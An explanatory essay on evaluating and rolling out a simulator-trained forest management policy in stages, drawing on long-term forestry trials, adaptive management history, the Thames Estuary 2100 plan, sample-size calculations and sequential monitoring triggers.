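Within one plot, tree age and calendar year increase together. The model can separate their effects only because foresters planted the plots at different times, so trees of many ages grew through the same years.

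Height growth declined between 2000 and 2020 in 16 of the 18 species, probably because droughts became more frequent, though Engel and colleagues draw no conclusions about three of the 16 because the estimates were so erratic. Growth of Douglas fir, for example, had been rising for more than sixty years before the decline. A forester who consulted the plots in 1999 would have had excellent, accurate evidence for planting more of it, but no warning of the next twenty years.

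The result also depends on what is measured. On 60 unmanaged plots of Scots pine and sessile oak, wood volume grew faster at a given age than it had before 1960, with no decline after 2000. But this measure excludes losses to storms and other disturbances, which could cancel the gain. Engel and colleagues decline to recommend any species for the future.

They do recommend paying more attention to where the seed comes from, because trees of the same species from different regions may cope differently with drought. But the foresters who set up the plots rarely recorded the source of their seed. An agency starting a trial now can't foresee every question people will want the trial to answer in 2080, but it can record where its seedlings came from and store some samples.

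### Treating sites of different ages as one site

The Brandenburg results also show what can go wrong when a researcher uses sites of different ages in place of time. Suppose that, in some forest, stands of every age grew 4 cubic metres per hectare a year until 1986 and 6 afterwards. In 2026, a researcher measures a stand that is 40 years old and another that is 80:

40-year-old stand: 40 × 6 = 240 cubic metres per hectare

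80-year-old stand: 40 × 4 + 40 × 6 = 400 cubic metres per hectare

The older stand grew 6 cubic metres a year between the ages of 40 and 80, but the researcher concludes that a stand gains only 4 a year, or 160 in total. Both measurements are correct, but the two stands grew differently before age 40. Measuring the same plot in 1986 and again in 2026 would have given the right answer.

Differences in soil can bias the comparison too. If foresters felled the stands on good soil first, the remaining old stands will mostly be on poor soil, and forest growth will seem to slow with age more than it does. The method is most reliable for processes that don't depend much on the period in which they occur, and when researchers can check it against repeated measurements from at least a few sites.

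### The Elliott forest, where results are decades away

The Elliott State Research Forest covers about 33,500 hectares of Oregon's Coast Range. Researchers at Oregon State University designed an experiment there to compare three ways of combining timber production with conservation, including two versions of one of them. Land sharing means harvesting lightly everywhere. Land sparing means clear-cutting and replanting half of an area and leaving the other half alone. Triad management mixes light harvesting, clear-cutting and reserves. An early draft of the design (Oregon State University, 2020) divided the experimental area into 46 small watersheds to give each treatment several replicates. All the treatments are meant to yield the same amount of timber per hectare, so their effects on carbon and wildlife are easier to compare.

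The long-term results will not emerge for decades, so Mast (2024) simulated the plan up to 2100 in *Simulating Forest Dynamics, Disturbance, and Management in the Elliott State Research Forest*, with ten runs under each of five climates.

| Strategy | Light harvesting | Clear-cutting | Reserve | Increase in total carbon by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land sharing | 100 per cent | 0 | 0 | 18.3 per cent |
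| Triad, closer to sharing | 60 per cent | 20 per cent | 20 per cent | 21.0 per cent |
| Triad, closer to sparing | 20 per cent | 40 per cent | 40 per cent | 24.6 per cent |
| Land sparing | 0 | 50 per cent | 50 per cent | 22.9 per cent |

Land sharing stored the least carbon but scored nearly twice as high as the other strategies on an index of tree and shrub diversity. In the two hottest climates, total carbon levelled off and began to fall towards the end of the century.

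These results are useful as forecasts for the experiment to test, but they can't replace it. Wind is the main natural disturbance in the forest, and trees at the edge of a clear-cut are especially exposed to it. The simulator ignores edges, even though the strategies differ in how much they clear-cut. Mast also calibrated the simulated fires to recent decades, so the largest burned about 14 hectares, whereas a fire in 1868 burned about 5,000. The simulated growth was calibrated against inventory plots of different ages, so it also relies on comparing different sites instead of following the same sites over time.

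Each strategy was also simulated only in its own part of the forest, as in the real plan. The land-sharing area started with few of the 110-year-old stands that were common elsewhere, so some of the differences in the table may come from the forest's starting condition. A simulator, unlike a field trial, could remove this doubt by running every strategy on the same land.

The field experiment has had a difficult start. In November 2023, Oregon State University's president decided not to ask its trustees to approve a role for the university in managing the forest. The university's *Elliott State Research Forest* attributes the decision to Tribal concerns about the plans, the university's own concerns about selling carbon offsets, and growing restrictions on management and research. The Oregon Department of State Lands took over. Its February 2026 briefing to legislators, *Elliott State Research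 Forest* (Oregon Department of State Lands, 2026), still listed the research consortium as "under evaluation".

The first harvests since the Elliott became a research forest began in September 2026, on 501 acres (about 200 hectares) at two sites, according to the Oregon Department of State Lands' project page, *Elliott State Research Forest*. The department's plan for 2025 to 2027 describes the overall research approach as still in development, so it isn't clear how closely the research will follow the original design. For its first sales, the department was sensibly cautious and chose stands under 70 years old, outside the habitat of the marbled murrelet, a protected seabird. However, these harvests will provide little evidence about harvesting in older forest.

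Even established trials can lose the institutions that run them. Jacobs (2026) reports in *House Passes Bill to Transfer Historic Arkansas Research Forest to State Control* that the US House of Representatives has passed a bill to transfer the Crossett Experimental Forest to the state of Arkansas while federal forestry research sites face closure. Hammond, Nitschke and colleagues (2026) describe in *Scientists Revisited a Forest Experiment That Was Forgotten for 30 Years* how researchers recently returned to a mountain ash experiment in Australia that had been forgotten for thirty years. An agency looking for old trials should therefore search its own archives as well as the published literature.

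### New combinations of familiar actions

Old trials usually test one action at a time, or a few fixed programmes. A learned policy may combine the same actions in an order nobody tried. Suppose an old trial on the invented agency's land had three treatments, with these results over fifty years:

no thinning: 250 cubic metres per hectare

thinning in the first decade only: 260

thinning in the second decade only: 262

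Adding the two gains, 10 and 12, gives a prediction of 272 for a stand thinned in both decades. But if two thinnings in a row expose the trees to wind damage, the real figure might be 240. Statisticians call the difference of −32 an interaction. A trial can measure it only if some plots were thinned in both decades, and this trial had no such plots.

Few trials can test more than a handful of the 32 possible sequences of thinning and waiting, but the agency doesn't need them all. Two thinnings forty years apart probably have little influence on each other, so adding their effects is reasonable. Adding the effects of thinnings in successive decades is harder to justify, because the trees may not have had time to grow firmer roots and stems in between. Foresters and biologists have to judge which interactions are plausible, and the trial has to include sequences that test them.

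A new climate raises a similar difficulty, though old trials can still help. Brandenburg had three severe drought years in a row from 2018 to 2020. Foresters could compare how thinned and unthinned plots came through where the two stood side by side. This would be evidence about thinning in a three-year drought, but not in a longer one, because trees that survive three dry years on their reserves may die in the fifth.

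Accelerated tests can fill some of the gaps. Researchers can put a roof over a plot to keep off the rain, or pull trees over with a winch to measure how much wind they would withstand, but they can't make a stand grow fifty years' worth of wood in five. Accelerated tests are therefore better for finding out whether a particular danger is real than for confirming the policy's total gain. They are more convincing if researchers have run the same test on an older treatment whose long-term results are known. The Federal Highway Administration suggests combining accelerated tests with its long-term road records in this way to predict how new paving materials will perform.

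### Whether a trial covers the candidate policy

An analyst can compare the policy's simulated decisions with an old trial's records, just as with the conditions in which the simulator passed its hindcast. For the invented agency and a thinning trial that began in 1970, the comparison might look like this:

| | Under the candidate policy | In the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Age of stands when thinned | 25 to 80 years | 30 to 60 years |
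| Soil | Mineral and peat | Mineral only |
| Thinning in two successive decades | About 1,000 stands | Never |
| Longest severe drought | Six years | Three years |

The analyst should look for trial plots that resemble each simulated stand in all the important respects at once, because checking each row separately can miss gaps. For example, a trial might cover wide ranges of age and density by including young dense stands and old sparse ones, but contain no old dense stands.

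The analyst should also check that researchers assigned the treatments randomly, that the records account for every plot that dropped out, and that the plots weren't all on one hillside, where a single storm could affect them all.

A trial may cover most of a policy's decisions but few of those that give the policy its advantage. Suppose 70 per cent of the simulated decisions resemble something in the trial. The analyst then simulates a restricted policy, which follows the candidate policy in those situations and current practice everywhere else. Suppose this restricted policy gains only 8 of the predicted 25 cubic metres per hectare over fifty years, or 0.16 a year, when the agency requires 0.2. Even if the trial confirmed the simulator's predictions for every situation it covers, most of the claimed gain would still depend on the simulator alone.

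The director could ask the contractor to retrain the policy without successive thinnings and see how much of the gain remains. The agency could also thin a few plots in 2027 and again in 2037, and thin adjacent plots only once. If a severe storm came in the following years, foresters could see by the 2040s whether the second thinning had made the damage worse.

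## Introducing the policy in stages

Suppose the candidate policy has done well in several simulators and the old field trials contain no evidence against it. The director can then introduce it in stages rather than use it in all 3,000 stands at once or reject it. The agency can begin where a mistake would do little harm, and extend the policy each time it passes a stage gate, a condition the agency set in advance.

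### From silent advice to general use

In the first stage, foresters decide as usual while the software records what the candidate policy would have done. In a year with 300 decisions, the policy's choice might differ from the foresters' on 120. The policy might recommend thinning on ground too wet for machines, or switch from thinning to waiting after someone corrects a tree count by 2 per cent. If foresters write down why they disagreed, the agency also collects information missing from its old records, such as which stands have root rot. This stage puts no trees at risk because nobody acts on the policy's recommendations, but for the same reason it can't show how trees would respond to them.

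The agency can then let foresters act on the advice, with an expert reviewing every recommendation. A reviewer who walks through the stand can catch errors that don't show up in the database. But if a reviewer approves 299 of 300 recommendations, the policy may be excellent or the reviewer may have stopped checking. The agency can find out which by including a few recommendations that other experts have already judged wrong. Growth in these stands is poor evidence about the policy, because if reviewers overrule it wherever they expect trouble, the stands where they follow it will do better than the rest even if the policy is useless.

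At the next stage, the agency avoids this bias by using a lottery to decide which stands follow the candidate policy and which stay with current practice. If the lottery also chooses between thinning and waiting in some stands, the agency will know the exact probability of each action and can use the records to judge later policies. In *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision-support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments*, Alves, Laurentino and colleagues (2026) used data from fixed randomised tests in this way to screen new policies before release. They then checked the policies in a simulator with exactly the same reward probabilities as the original data, which they call a best case because real conditions drift.

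A small trial can also miss effects that appear only at full scale. *Challenges in adaptive management of riparian and coastal ecosystems* (Walters, 1997) describes an example from the Fraser River in British Columbia. Walters and Hilborn proposed cutting the sockeye salmon catch to see whether the depleted population would recover to much higher numbers. Government biologists preferred to vary the number of spawning fish at one or a few sites, which would cost the fishery less. Walters and Hilborn objected that salmon might return to abandoned spawning grounds only when the whole population was large, so a small test could fail even if the idea was right. Pink salmon in the same river had grown from a few thousand in one upriver tributary in the early 1950s to several million by the late 1980s.

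A few hundred thinned stands scattered among unthinned ones can't show how beetles or wind would move through a forest where most stands had been thinned. The agency will learn that only as it extends the policy, which is a reason to extend it in steps and keep a permanent holdout on the old policy.

### Why an ordinary gradual rollout is too fast

A common way to introduce a new system is to extend it by the same share every year and stop if something goes wrong. This limits the damage only if problems appear faster than the system spreads. By the time the first result arrives, the number of stands on the new policy is

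stands added per year × lag in years

up to the total of 3,000. Because the candidate policy should fall behind at first, suppose foresters need 15 years to see whether it works.

| Rollout | Stands on the candidate policy when the first result arrives |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent of stands a year | 3,000 |
| 2 per cent of stands a year | 900 |
| Fixed pilot of 5 per cent | 150 |

At 10 per cent a year, the agency finishes the rollout five years before it learns anything about the outcome. If results took a month to appear, the agency, working at the same rate, would commit only 25 stands before seeing any.

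At some gates, the agency has to rely partly on early evidence, such as surrogates it has tested on old trials. If it waited 15 years for outcomes at each of four gates, it would need 60 years, which is longer than the policy's whole horizon.

### How many stands a trial needs

The fixed pilot risks the fewest stands, but it may be too small to show anything. For two groups of equal size, the usual formula is

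stands per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation)² / (difference)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 per cent significance level, which means that a policy with no effect would appear to have one in 5 per cent of trials. The 0.84 corresponds to 80 per cent power, an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Growth over a few years varies more between stands than growth over fifty, so assume a standard deviation of 2.5 cubic metres per hectare a year. To detect the predicted gain of 0.5, the agency needs

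2 × 7.85 × 2.5² / 0.5² = about 392 stands per group

This assumes that every stand provides independent evidence. In practice, the agency would do better to assign whole clusters of neighbouring stands, because wind and beetles that move from a thinned stand into an unthinned one would blur the comparison. But neighbours share soil and weather, so ten of them provide less information than ten scattered stands. If growth within a cluster has a correlation of 0.1, the required number rises by a factor of

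1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9

and each group needs about 745 stands. The two groups together would take up half the forest.

The agency can expose fewer stands to the candidate policy by making the groups unequal. If all the remaining stands serve as the comparison group, about 440 stands on the candidate policy are enough, even if stands are assigned in clusters. The agency would have to measure the whole forest, but would put only 15 per cent of it at risk. It can also measure each stand's growth before the trial. If earlier growth has a correlation of 0.7 with later growth, adjusting for it cuts the number of stands needed by about half.

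By the same calculation, a pilot of 150 stands in 15 clusters would have a 41 per cent chance of detecting a gain of 0.5. A rollout of 2 per cent a year would take six and a half years to enrol the 392 stands needed even without clustering. By the time all of them had grown for 15 years, about 1,290 stands would be on the policy.

These figures are for showing that the gain is above zero, but the agency's written claim requires a gain of at least 0.2. If the true gain is 0.5, showing that it exceeds 0.2 means detecting a difference of 0.3, which takes 1,090 stands per group without clusters and 2,070 with them. The agency doesn't have that many stands, however it divides them. A good result after 15 years could therefore justify extending the policy, but it would probably leave the written claim unproven.

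### A holdout that lasts fifty years

The holdout can eventually settle the claim, because good and bad years partly cancel out over a long period. If fifty-year growth has a standard deviation of 1 cubic metre per hectare a year, as assumed earlier, a holdout of 180 stands in 18 clusters gives an 80 per cent chance of showing that a true gain of 0.5 exceeds 0.2. The agency might set aside 300 stands, since it will probably sell some or treat some by mistake.

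Keeping 300 stands on the old policy gives up a tenth of the gain if the candidate policy is good. Later directors will be tempted to end the holdout after the first encouraging results, and budget officers will ask why the agency still manages a tenth of its forest under an outdated policy. But without the holdout, nobody in 2060 could tell whether poor growth came from the new policy or from the climate.

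The agency also has to define the old policy. Current practice will change as foresters retire, and those who work with the system every day may start to copy its choices in the holdout. The agency should therefore write down current practice as rules and have foresters follow them in the holdout for the full fifty years. If practice elsewhere improves, the agency can add a group managed by the improved rules and keep the original holdout unchanged.

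The holdout clusters should be selected at random from different parts of the forest before the rollout begins. If foresters choose the clusters, they may offer the stands they care least about.

### A timetable for the invented agency

Together, these numbers suggest a plan like this:

| Start of year | Stands on the candidate policy | Evidence required first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None, advice only | Good results in several simulators |
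| 2 | Up to 60, each reviewed by an expert | No recommendation broke the law or the soil rule |
| 4 | Up to 500, including 440 chosen by lottery | Reviewers caught the planted errors |
| 9 | Up to 900 | Five years of growth close to the forecast, with root damage and wind losses within their limits |
| 19 | Up to 2,700, with 300 in the holdout | Fifteen years of measurements, with growth now ahead of current practice |

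The agency reaches general use after 18 years instead of 60, and until then at least 2,100 stands stay on current practice.

The gate in year 9 compares growth with the forecast rather than with current practice, because the candidate policy should still be behind current practice then. With 440 stands, the agency could easily distinguish the forecast growth of 4.5 cubic metres per hectare a year from growth of 3.5. A match would show that the simulator predicted the early years correctly, which is weaker evidence than a gain over current practice, so passing the gate allows only 900 stands.

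Each limit should be a number of stands that the agency could accept having managed badly. The agency should also decide beforehand what to do if the evidence is unclear, and the safest rule is to keep the number of stands the same. If the contractor updates the policy every few years, the results from the year 4 stands will be for a version that nobody uses by year 19, so the agency should send any substantially different version back to the lottery.

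### What it is worth to keep options open

Waiting has extra value when a decision is irreversible and better information is coming. Arrow and Fisher showed this for the development of wild land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Preserving the land keeps open the option of building on it later, whereas building destroys the wilderness permanently. Economists call the extra value of preservation quasi-option value, and even someone who cares only about average outcomes, not risk, should count it.

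Suppose the invented agency thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the policy gains €1,000 per stand and a 40 per cent chance that it loses €1,000. Adopting it everywhere now is worth

0.6 × 1,000 − 0.4 × 1,000 = €200 per stand

If the agency waits 15 years, learns which is true and adopts the policy only if it is good, the value at 3 per cent interest is

0.6 × 1,000 / 1.03¹⁵ = €385 per stand

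Adopting the policy after 15 years without having learned anything in the meantime would be worth €128. The €257 difference is the value of learning before committing.

In Arrow and Fisher's model, information arrives as time passes. But an agency that tries the policy nowhere will learn very little about it, however long it waits, so waiting has little value without the trial. With these figures, a director who is more than about 74 per cent sure that the policy is good should adopt it at once, because delay loses more than the information would gain. At 1 per cent interest the threshold rises to 88 per cent, since delay then loses less.

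A reversible action can sometimes replace an irreversible one. Walters describes a dispute over nuclear power stations on the Hudson River, whose water intakes draw in fish larvae. Environmental groups wanted cooling towers, which could have cost $1 billion. For several million dollars a year, the operators could instead have shut the reactors down for refuelling in the same years, so that the intakes drew in fewer larvae every other year and biologists could compare those years with the others. If there was a 10 per cent chance that a court would order the towers, the expected cost of doing nothing was $100 million. A forest agency can do something similar by thinning lightly at first, because it can remove more trees later.

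### Adaptive management on paper and in practice

Ecologists have recommended this kind of staged learning, which they call adaptive management, since the 1970s. In the active form, which the ecologist C. S. Holling developed with Walters, scientists and managers first combine what they know in a computer model. They use it to compare policies, rule some out, and identify the gaps in knowledge that matter most. Managers then fill those gaps with full-scale experiments, using policies to "probe the responses of ecosystems" (Lee 1999, *Appraising Adaptive Management*). In the passive form, managers follow their best current model everywhere and revise it as results come in. This is cheaper but usually leaves them with nothing to compare the results against.

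Few of these plans have led to an experiment. Over twenty years, Walters took part in 25 planning exercises for rivers and coasts. Seven led to large experiments, and only two of those had adequate controls and replication. In two other cases, the planners could not find a practical experiment. The rest disappeared or never got past building models.

Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer (2013), in *Adaptive management of biological systems*, searched the scientific literature and found 1,336 articles on adaptive management, of which 61 claimed to put it into practice. Those 61 articles described 54 projects. Of these, 27 had quantitative results, and only 13 compared the results with an explicit model of how the system worked.

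Even these 13 projects were mostly short, with a median of eight years according to the durations listed in the review. Only wolf management in the Yukon, at 17 years, and the American system for setting duck hunting quotas, at 25, had lasted as long as the invented agency's 15-year lag. The count probably misses some good projects, because agencies often publish their work in technical reports that the search didn't cover. Another 58 articles described projects that were just starting, so a later count might be higher.

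### Why the experiments rarely happen

One reason is that modelling replaces the experiment. In seven of Walters's cases, agencies responded to the first model by paying for more detailed ones. They hoped that enough detail would reveal the best policy, but several models can fit the same history and still predict different results for a new policy. A director should therefore be wary if the contractor offers a better simulator instead of a trial.

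The costs of an experiment also come early and the benefits late. Walters notes that experiments seldom look worthwhile at discount rates of 3 per cent or more, because the knowledge mainly helps the next generation of managers. Approving an experiment exposes an official to immediate complaints and the risk of embarrassment, so it is rational for the official to ask for further study and leave the decision to a successor, even when the delay is bad for the forest.

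Agencies also often believe they have to sound certain. On the Columbia River, dam operators released extra water in spring to help young salmon reach the sea, at a cost of more than $40 million a year in lost electricity. Ocean conditions and hatchery management were changing at the same time, so nobody could tell how much the water helped. Walters suggests that the operators could have spent less and learned more by alternating high and normal flows in a planned sequence, but they would have had to admit that they didn't know whether the policy worked.

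Long projects can also end by accident. Westgate and colleagues list budget cuts, policy changes, fires, floods, and the departure of the one person who kept the project going. Their most practical remedy is to build the experiment into work the organisation already does, and they cite a replicated logging experiment arranged around ordinary timber harvests. The invented agency could do this easily, because its foresters will be thinning stands anyway and the lottery only changes which stands they thin.

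### The Northwest Forest Plan

The most ambitious attempt in forestry began in 1994, when the American government adopted the Northwest Forest Plan for about 10 million hectares of federal land in Washington, Oregon and northern California. The plan put nearly 80 per cent of the land in reserves, partly to protect old forest and the northern spotted owl. It also set aside ten adaptive management areas, about 600,000 hectares in all, where foresters could test the plan's rules and try alternatives.

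For *Adaptive Management and the Northwest Forest Plan* (2003), Stankey, Bormann and colleagues interviewed 50 people who had worked on the plan's adaptive management areas or helped design them. The areas' coordinators were enthusiastic but had received no training or support staff. Most could spend only 20 to 25 per cent of their time on the job, and much of the funding ended in 1998. *Learning to Manage a Complex Ecosystem* (Stankey, Bormann and Clark, 2006), a fuller evaluation, concluded that virtually nobody had tested the plan's rules, although testing them was one of the areas' main purposes.

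Legal caution stopped some experiments before they started. One researcher wanted to compare ways of producing old forest beside streams. Fishery biologists and regulators opposed the trial because the researcher couldn't guarantee that it would not harm salmon, even though an experiment is only needed when its result is uncertain. Official guidance did allow the areas to depart from the plan's rules under certain conditions, but Stankey and colleagues found little sign that managers had worked with regulators to use this flexibility, so the law was not the only obstacle.

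Foresters have run two large experiments in Oregon. On 23,000 hectares around Blue River, they began to imitate natural disturbances as an alternative to the plan's reserves, but without a control area or replication. The Five Rivers project was better designed, because it compares three ways of managing roads, plantations and streams, each on four randomly chosen areas of about 530 hectares.

The plan's defenders reply that critics looked for learning in the wrong part of the plan. In *Adaptive management of forest ecosystems*, Bormann, Haynes and Martin (2007) accept that setting land aside worked poorly, but argue that formal steps and a commitment to monitoring worked better. Monitoring became established across the whole region, and after ten years its results led to new priorities, which they count as one complete cycle of adaptive management.

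This suggests that an agency should write regular reviews into its plan instead of relying on a special area and a few enthusiasts. But regional monitoring shows only how the forest changed under the plan, not how it would have changed under another one. According to a US Forest Service presentation on the first decade, comparing the plan with other approaches "remains a necessary and urgent task", and most of the adaptive management areas were idle.

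The areas may now lose their special status. The US Forest Service has proposed managing them like ordinary land outside the reserves, except where they overlap with reserves, according to its fact sheet on the draft revision, *Northwest Forest Plan Amendment*. In March 2026 the Forest Service announced that it would do more analysis first and expected a final decision in early 2028 (Bagett, 2026). The invented agency's holdout would have to survive several such revisions, so that agency should give it a legal basis and its own budget from the start.

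### When the old policy does the harm

Caution about a new policy can keep a bad existing policy in place. The regulators asked for proof that the streamside experiment was safe but did not require the same proof for the existing rules. Stankey and colleagues point out that if those rules are ineffective, avoiding experiments may endanger the species the rules are meant to protect. Similarly, if a forest agency delays thinning, some stands may grow so crowded that thinning no longer helps them.

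The harm from delay is easier to count for bridges. Suppose that 3 per cent of an authority's 100 bridges fail each year under its present repair policy, and only 2 per cent would under a new one. Over 15 years, the present policy would lead to 45 failures and the new one to 30. A 5 per cent pilot would prevent fewer than one of the 15 avoidable failures. Using the new policy on half the bridges, chosen by lottery, would prevent seven or eight, and the authority would learn more than it could from a small pilot. A larger trial is therefore safer if the director has good reason to think that the old policy is dangerous.

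But the authority can't know in advance that the new policy is better. Even with half of its bridges on each policy, it would have only about a 25 per cent chance of getting a statistically significant result after 15 years. If ten such authorities ran the trial together on 1,000 bridges, they would have an 80 per cent chance of getting one after eight years.

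## Monitoring the policy and deciding when to change it

The invented agency plans to extend the candidate policy to 2,700 stands in 2045, with more than thirty years of the horizon left. By then, some of the reasons for approving it may no longer hold. Droughts may last longer than in any trial, or the contractor may have rewritten the software. Foresters will go on making about 300 decisions a year while the director decides whether the latest problem is serious enough to stop the policy.

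The director can settle much of this in advance. For each assumption behind the approval, the agency should record what its staff will measure, what will require them to act, who is responsible, and what that person must do.

### Turning an assumption into a trigger

In the agency's stress test, the policy's gain depended partly on k, the trees' real response to thinning as a fraction of the simulated response. Without extra storms, the gain was 0.5 × k. The approval therefore assumes that k is at least 0.4, the value needed for the required gain of 0.2. Foresters can estimate k by comparing thinned and unthinned stands in the lottery trial.

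A trigger at 0.4 would come too late. If each measurement takes five years, foresters will make another 1,500 decisions in the meantime, and a single extra storm would eliminate the remaining gain. The agency might set the trigger at 0.7, where the gain is still 0.35. The trigger's owner should be a post, such as the head of inventory, rather than a named person, because nobody will stay for fifty years. The response should be an action, such as suspending the policy's thinnings in the affected type of stand, because a review can go on for years while the thinning continues.

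*Designing a monitoring system to detect signals to adapt to uncertain climate change* (Haasnoot, van 't Klooster and van Alphen, 2018) describes how the Dutch Delta Programme, which plans the country's flood protection and freshwater supply, chooses what to monitor. The planners identify the main decisions and assumptions, what could undermine them, and what to measure to detect that. For each measurement, they record why they chose it and who collects it. One of the programme's assumptions is that the Rhine can't bring more than 18,000 cubic metres of water a second into the Netherlands, because a larger flow would flood Germany first. Higher German dikes could make that false even if the climate didn't change, so the planners also monitor developments upstream.

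### Adaptive pathways, step by step

A trigger is of little use if nobody has prepared the next action. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, propose a way to plan a whole sequence of actions. Their central idea is the adaptation tipping point, the conditions under which an action no longer meets its objectives. The date when this happens, which they call the action's sell-by date, depends on how the future turns out. They illustrate the method with the IJsselmeer, a large Dutch lake that stores fresh water:

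1. Describe the system and define success. For the lake, success means no floods and a water shortage at most once in ten years, for the next hundred years.
2. Compare this target with several possible futures in which nobody changes the present policy. The Dutch scenarios had the sea rising by 35 to 85 centimetres by 2100.
3. List possible actions, such as raising the lake and its dikes, installing large pumps or switching to crops that tolerate salt.
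4. Estimate each action's effects and sell-by date in every scenario. Current policy would last about 30 years, and improvements to the existing system would add about ten.
5. Join the actions into pathways, in which a new action takes over when the previous one stops working. Some combinations are impossible. If the planners use pumps to keep the lake at its present level, they can't also store more water by raising it.
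6. Choose a few preferred pathways, perhaps two to four, that reflect different views of what matters.
7. Decide what to monitor, set triggers and prepare a response to each.
8. Write the plan. It should separate what to do now from what can wait, and include whatever is necessary now to keep later options open.

The planners then carry out the immediate actions and start monitoring. A trigger can lead to four kinds of response. In the forest, a defensive action might be to explain the policy to worried landowners without changing it. A corrective action would adjust the policy, for example by forbidding thinning on exposed ridges. A capitalising action would take advantage of a favourable development, such as a new machine that damages roots less. If a basic assumption has clearly failed, the agency has to reassess the whole plan.

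Haasnoot and colleagues made many simplifying assumptions about the lake and presented it only as an illustration. London has used a plan of this kind for longer.

### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

The Thames Barrier is a row of steel gates that operators close when a high tide threatens London. The Environment Agency, which runs it, published a plan for the estuary's defences in 2012. The plan sets how high the defences must be after each upgrade, but the upgrade dates can change with the forecasts.

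One important limit is an average of 50 closures a year, since more would leave too little time for maintenance. Higher walls upstream let operators leave the gates open on more tides. Operators closed the barrier 50 times in the year from mid-2013, but this did not breach the limit. The agency told Carbon Brief that its figures are averages over time.

The Environment Agency checks how the Thames estuary has changed every five years and revises the plan every ten. Its ten-year monitoring review, *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), covered ten indicators, including sea level, river flows, the state of the defences, barrier closures and habitat. Sea level at Southend had risen by an average of 1.4 millimetres a year since 1911, but by 3.6 millimetres a year since 1990. The share of defences in the required condition had fallen from 98.6 to 97.5 per cent in five years, just below the target of 98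 per cent. Barrier closures showed no statistically significant increase.

The revision that followed, which the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* summarises, still changed two important dates:

| Step | Deadline in the 2012 plan | Deadline since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise defences upstream of the barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
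| Decide how to upgrade or replace the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the upgraded or new barrier working | 2070 | 2070 |

Brand and Haigh's *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool* explains the change from 2065 to 2050. Their model simulates many possible futures, with different storm surges, tidal cycles, river flows and forecasting errors, and counts the closures in each. The agency could then estimate when the average number of closures would reach 50. It brought the deadline forward by 15 years without waiting for the closures themselves to show a trend, which gives it more time to raise the walls. The drawback is that the new date depends on a simulator and on the agency's decision to plan for the highest official projection of sea-level rise.

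The agency had also underestimated how long planning takes. It now allows 10 to 15 years to plan the downstream defences, instead of 5. The 2040 deadline stayed the same, so the latest date to start planning moved from 2035 to between 2025 and 2030.

The dates may move again. The Environment Agency published a summary of its 15-year monitoring review in August 2026, according to the update log of its *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023). That month, The Greenwich Wire (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that officials had told ministers the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060. The officials expected closures to reach 50 a year by 2035. A new barrier could take 30 years to build, so a decision in 2040 is just early enough for 2070. A barrier needed in 2060 would require a decision by 2030, and one needed in 2050 would have required a decision by 2020.

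### Which signals come early enough

For any trigger, the latest date for a decision is likewise the date of the tipping point minus the time it takes to prepare and carry out the next action. The warning has to come before then.

Haasnoot and colleagues distinguish measurements of outside conditions, such as sea level, from measurements of performance, such as flood damage. Measurements of outside conditions usually give earlier warning because fewer other influences obscure the trend. But officials may find performance measurements more convincing, since they show harm to something the officials are responsible for. A forest agency should therefore track both drought and tree growth.

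Averages usually reveal a trend sooner than extremes do. Suppose the sea rises by 3.6 millimetres a year, the recent rate at Southend. Its yearly average might vary around the trend with a standard deviation of 30 millimetres, and the highest level of each year with one of 200. If the years are independent, the number of years it takes to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the trend at the 5 per cent level is roughly

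(9.7 × standard deviation / yearly trend)^(2/3)

This comes to 19 years for the average and 66 for the maximum. The average combines thousands of readings, so the weather on particular days mostly cancels out, whereas the maximum may depend on a single storm. A change in how often rare events happen is just as slow to appear. If a once-in-a-century storm becomes twice as likely, the chance of seeing none in twenty years falls only from 82 to 67 per cent.

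To get earlier signals, the Delta Programme tracks average summer river flow as well as extreme flows, combines records from ten rivers, and follows global sea level along with the level on the Dutch coast. It also counts the alarms that warn operators they may have to close a storm barrier, because alarms are more frequent than closures. Foresters could similarly count single trees blown down, without waiting for a storm to flatten a stand.

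Even averages may take too long to show a change. In the Thames review, 93 per cent of the river flows that analysts examined had increased over thirty years, but the agency still couldn't tell whether the increases were due to chance. An average can also miss a change that affects only the extremes, such as stronger storms in years with ordinary average winds. For such dangers, the agency may have to act on a simulator's forecast or build in a safety margin, because the measurements won't show soon enough whether the danger has increased.

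### False alarms from repeated checking

An agency that checks often will eventually find something alarming by chance. In ten independent tests at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40

Testing many indicators also raises the chance of a false alarm. The Thames review divides its ten indicators into 27 smaller ones. If an analyst tested all 27 at the 5 per cent level and they were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a single review would be 75 per cent. Testing one growing set of data ten times carries a lower chance, about 19 per cent, because the tests share data, but that is still almost four times the intended rate.

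Sequential tests keep the overall false-positive rate at 5 per cent. The simplest method divides that rate equally among the looks at the data, so each of ten looks uses a level of 0.5 per cent. Another method, the O'Brien–Fleming boundary, requires very strong evidence at first and less later. With five looks, the difference must exceed 4.56 standard errors at the first look and 2.04 at the last, compared with 1.96 for a single test. This boundary is suitable for deciding whether the policy has a benefit, because early results will be unclear anyway, but it is a poor way to watch for harm, because the agency would ignore fairly strong early evidence of damage.

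For harm, the agency could keep a running score that staff can check as often as they like. Call a year bad if storms and beetles destroy clearly more of the stands on the candidate policy than of those in the holdout. The approval assumed one bad year in 20, and the agency wants to know if the real rate is one in five. The score starts at 1. After a bad year, the analyst multiplies it by 0.20 / 0.05 = 4, and after any other year by 0.80 / 0.95 = 0.842. If the assumption is right, the score doesn't grow on average:

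0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 0.842 = 1

A score with this property can't be negative and has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, no matter how often anyone checks it. If the third, seventh and ninth years are bad, the score reaches 6.8 in the seventh and 22.8 in the ninth, which sets off the alarm.

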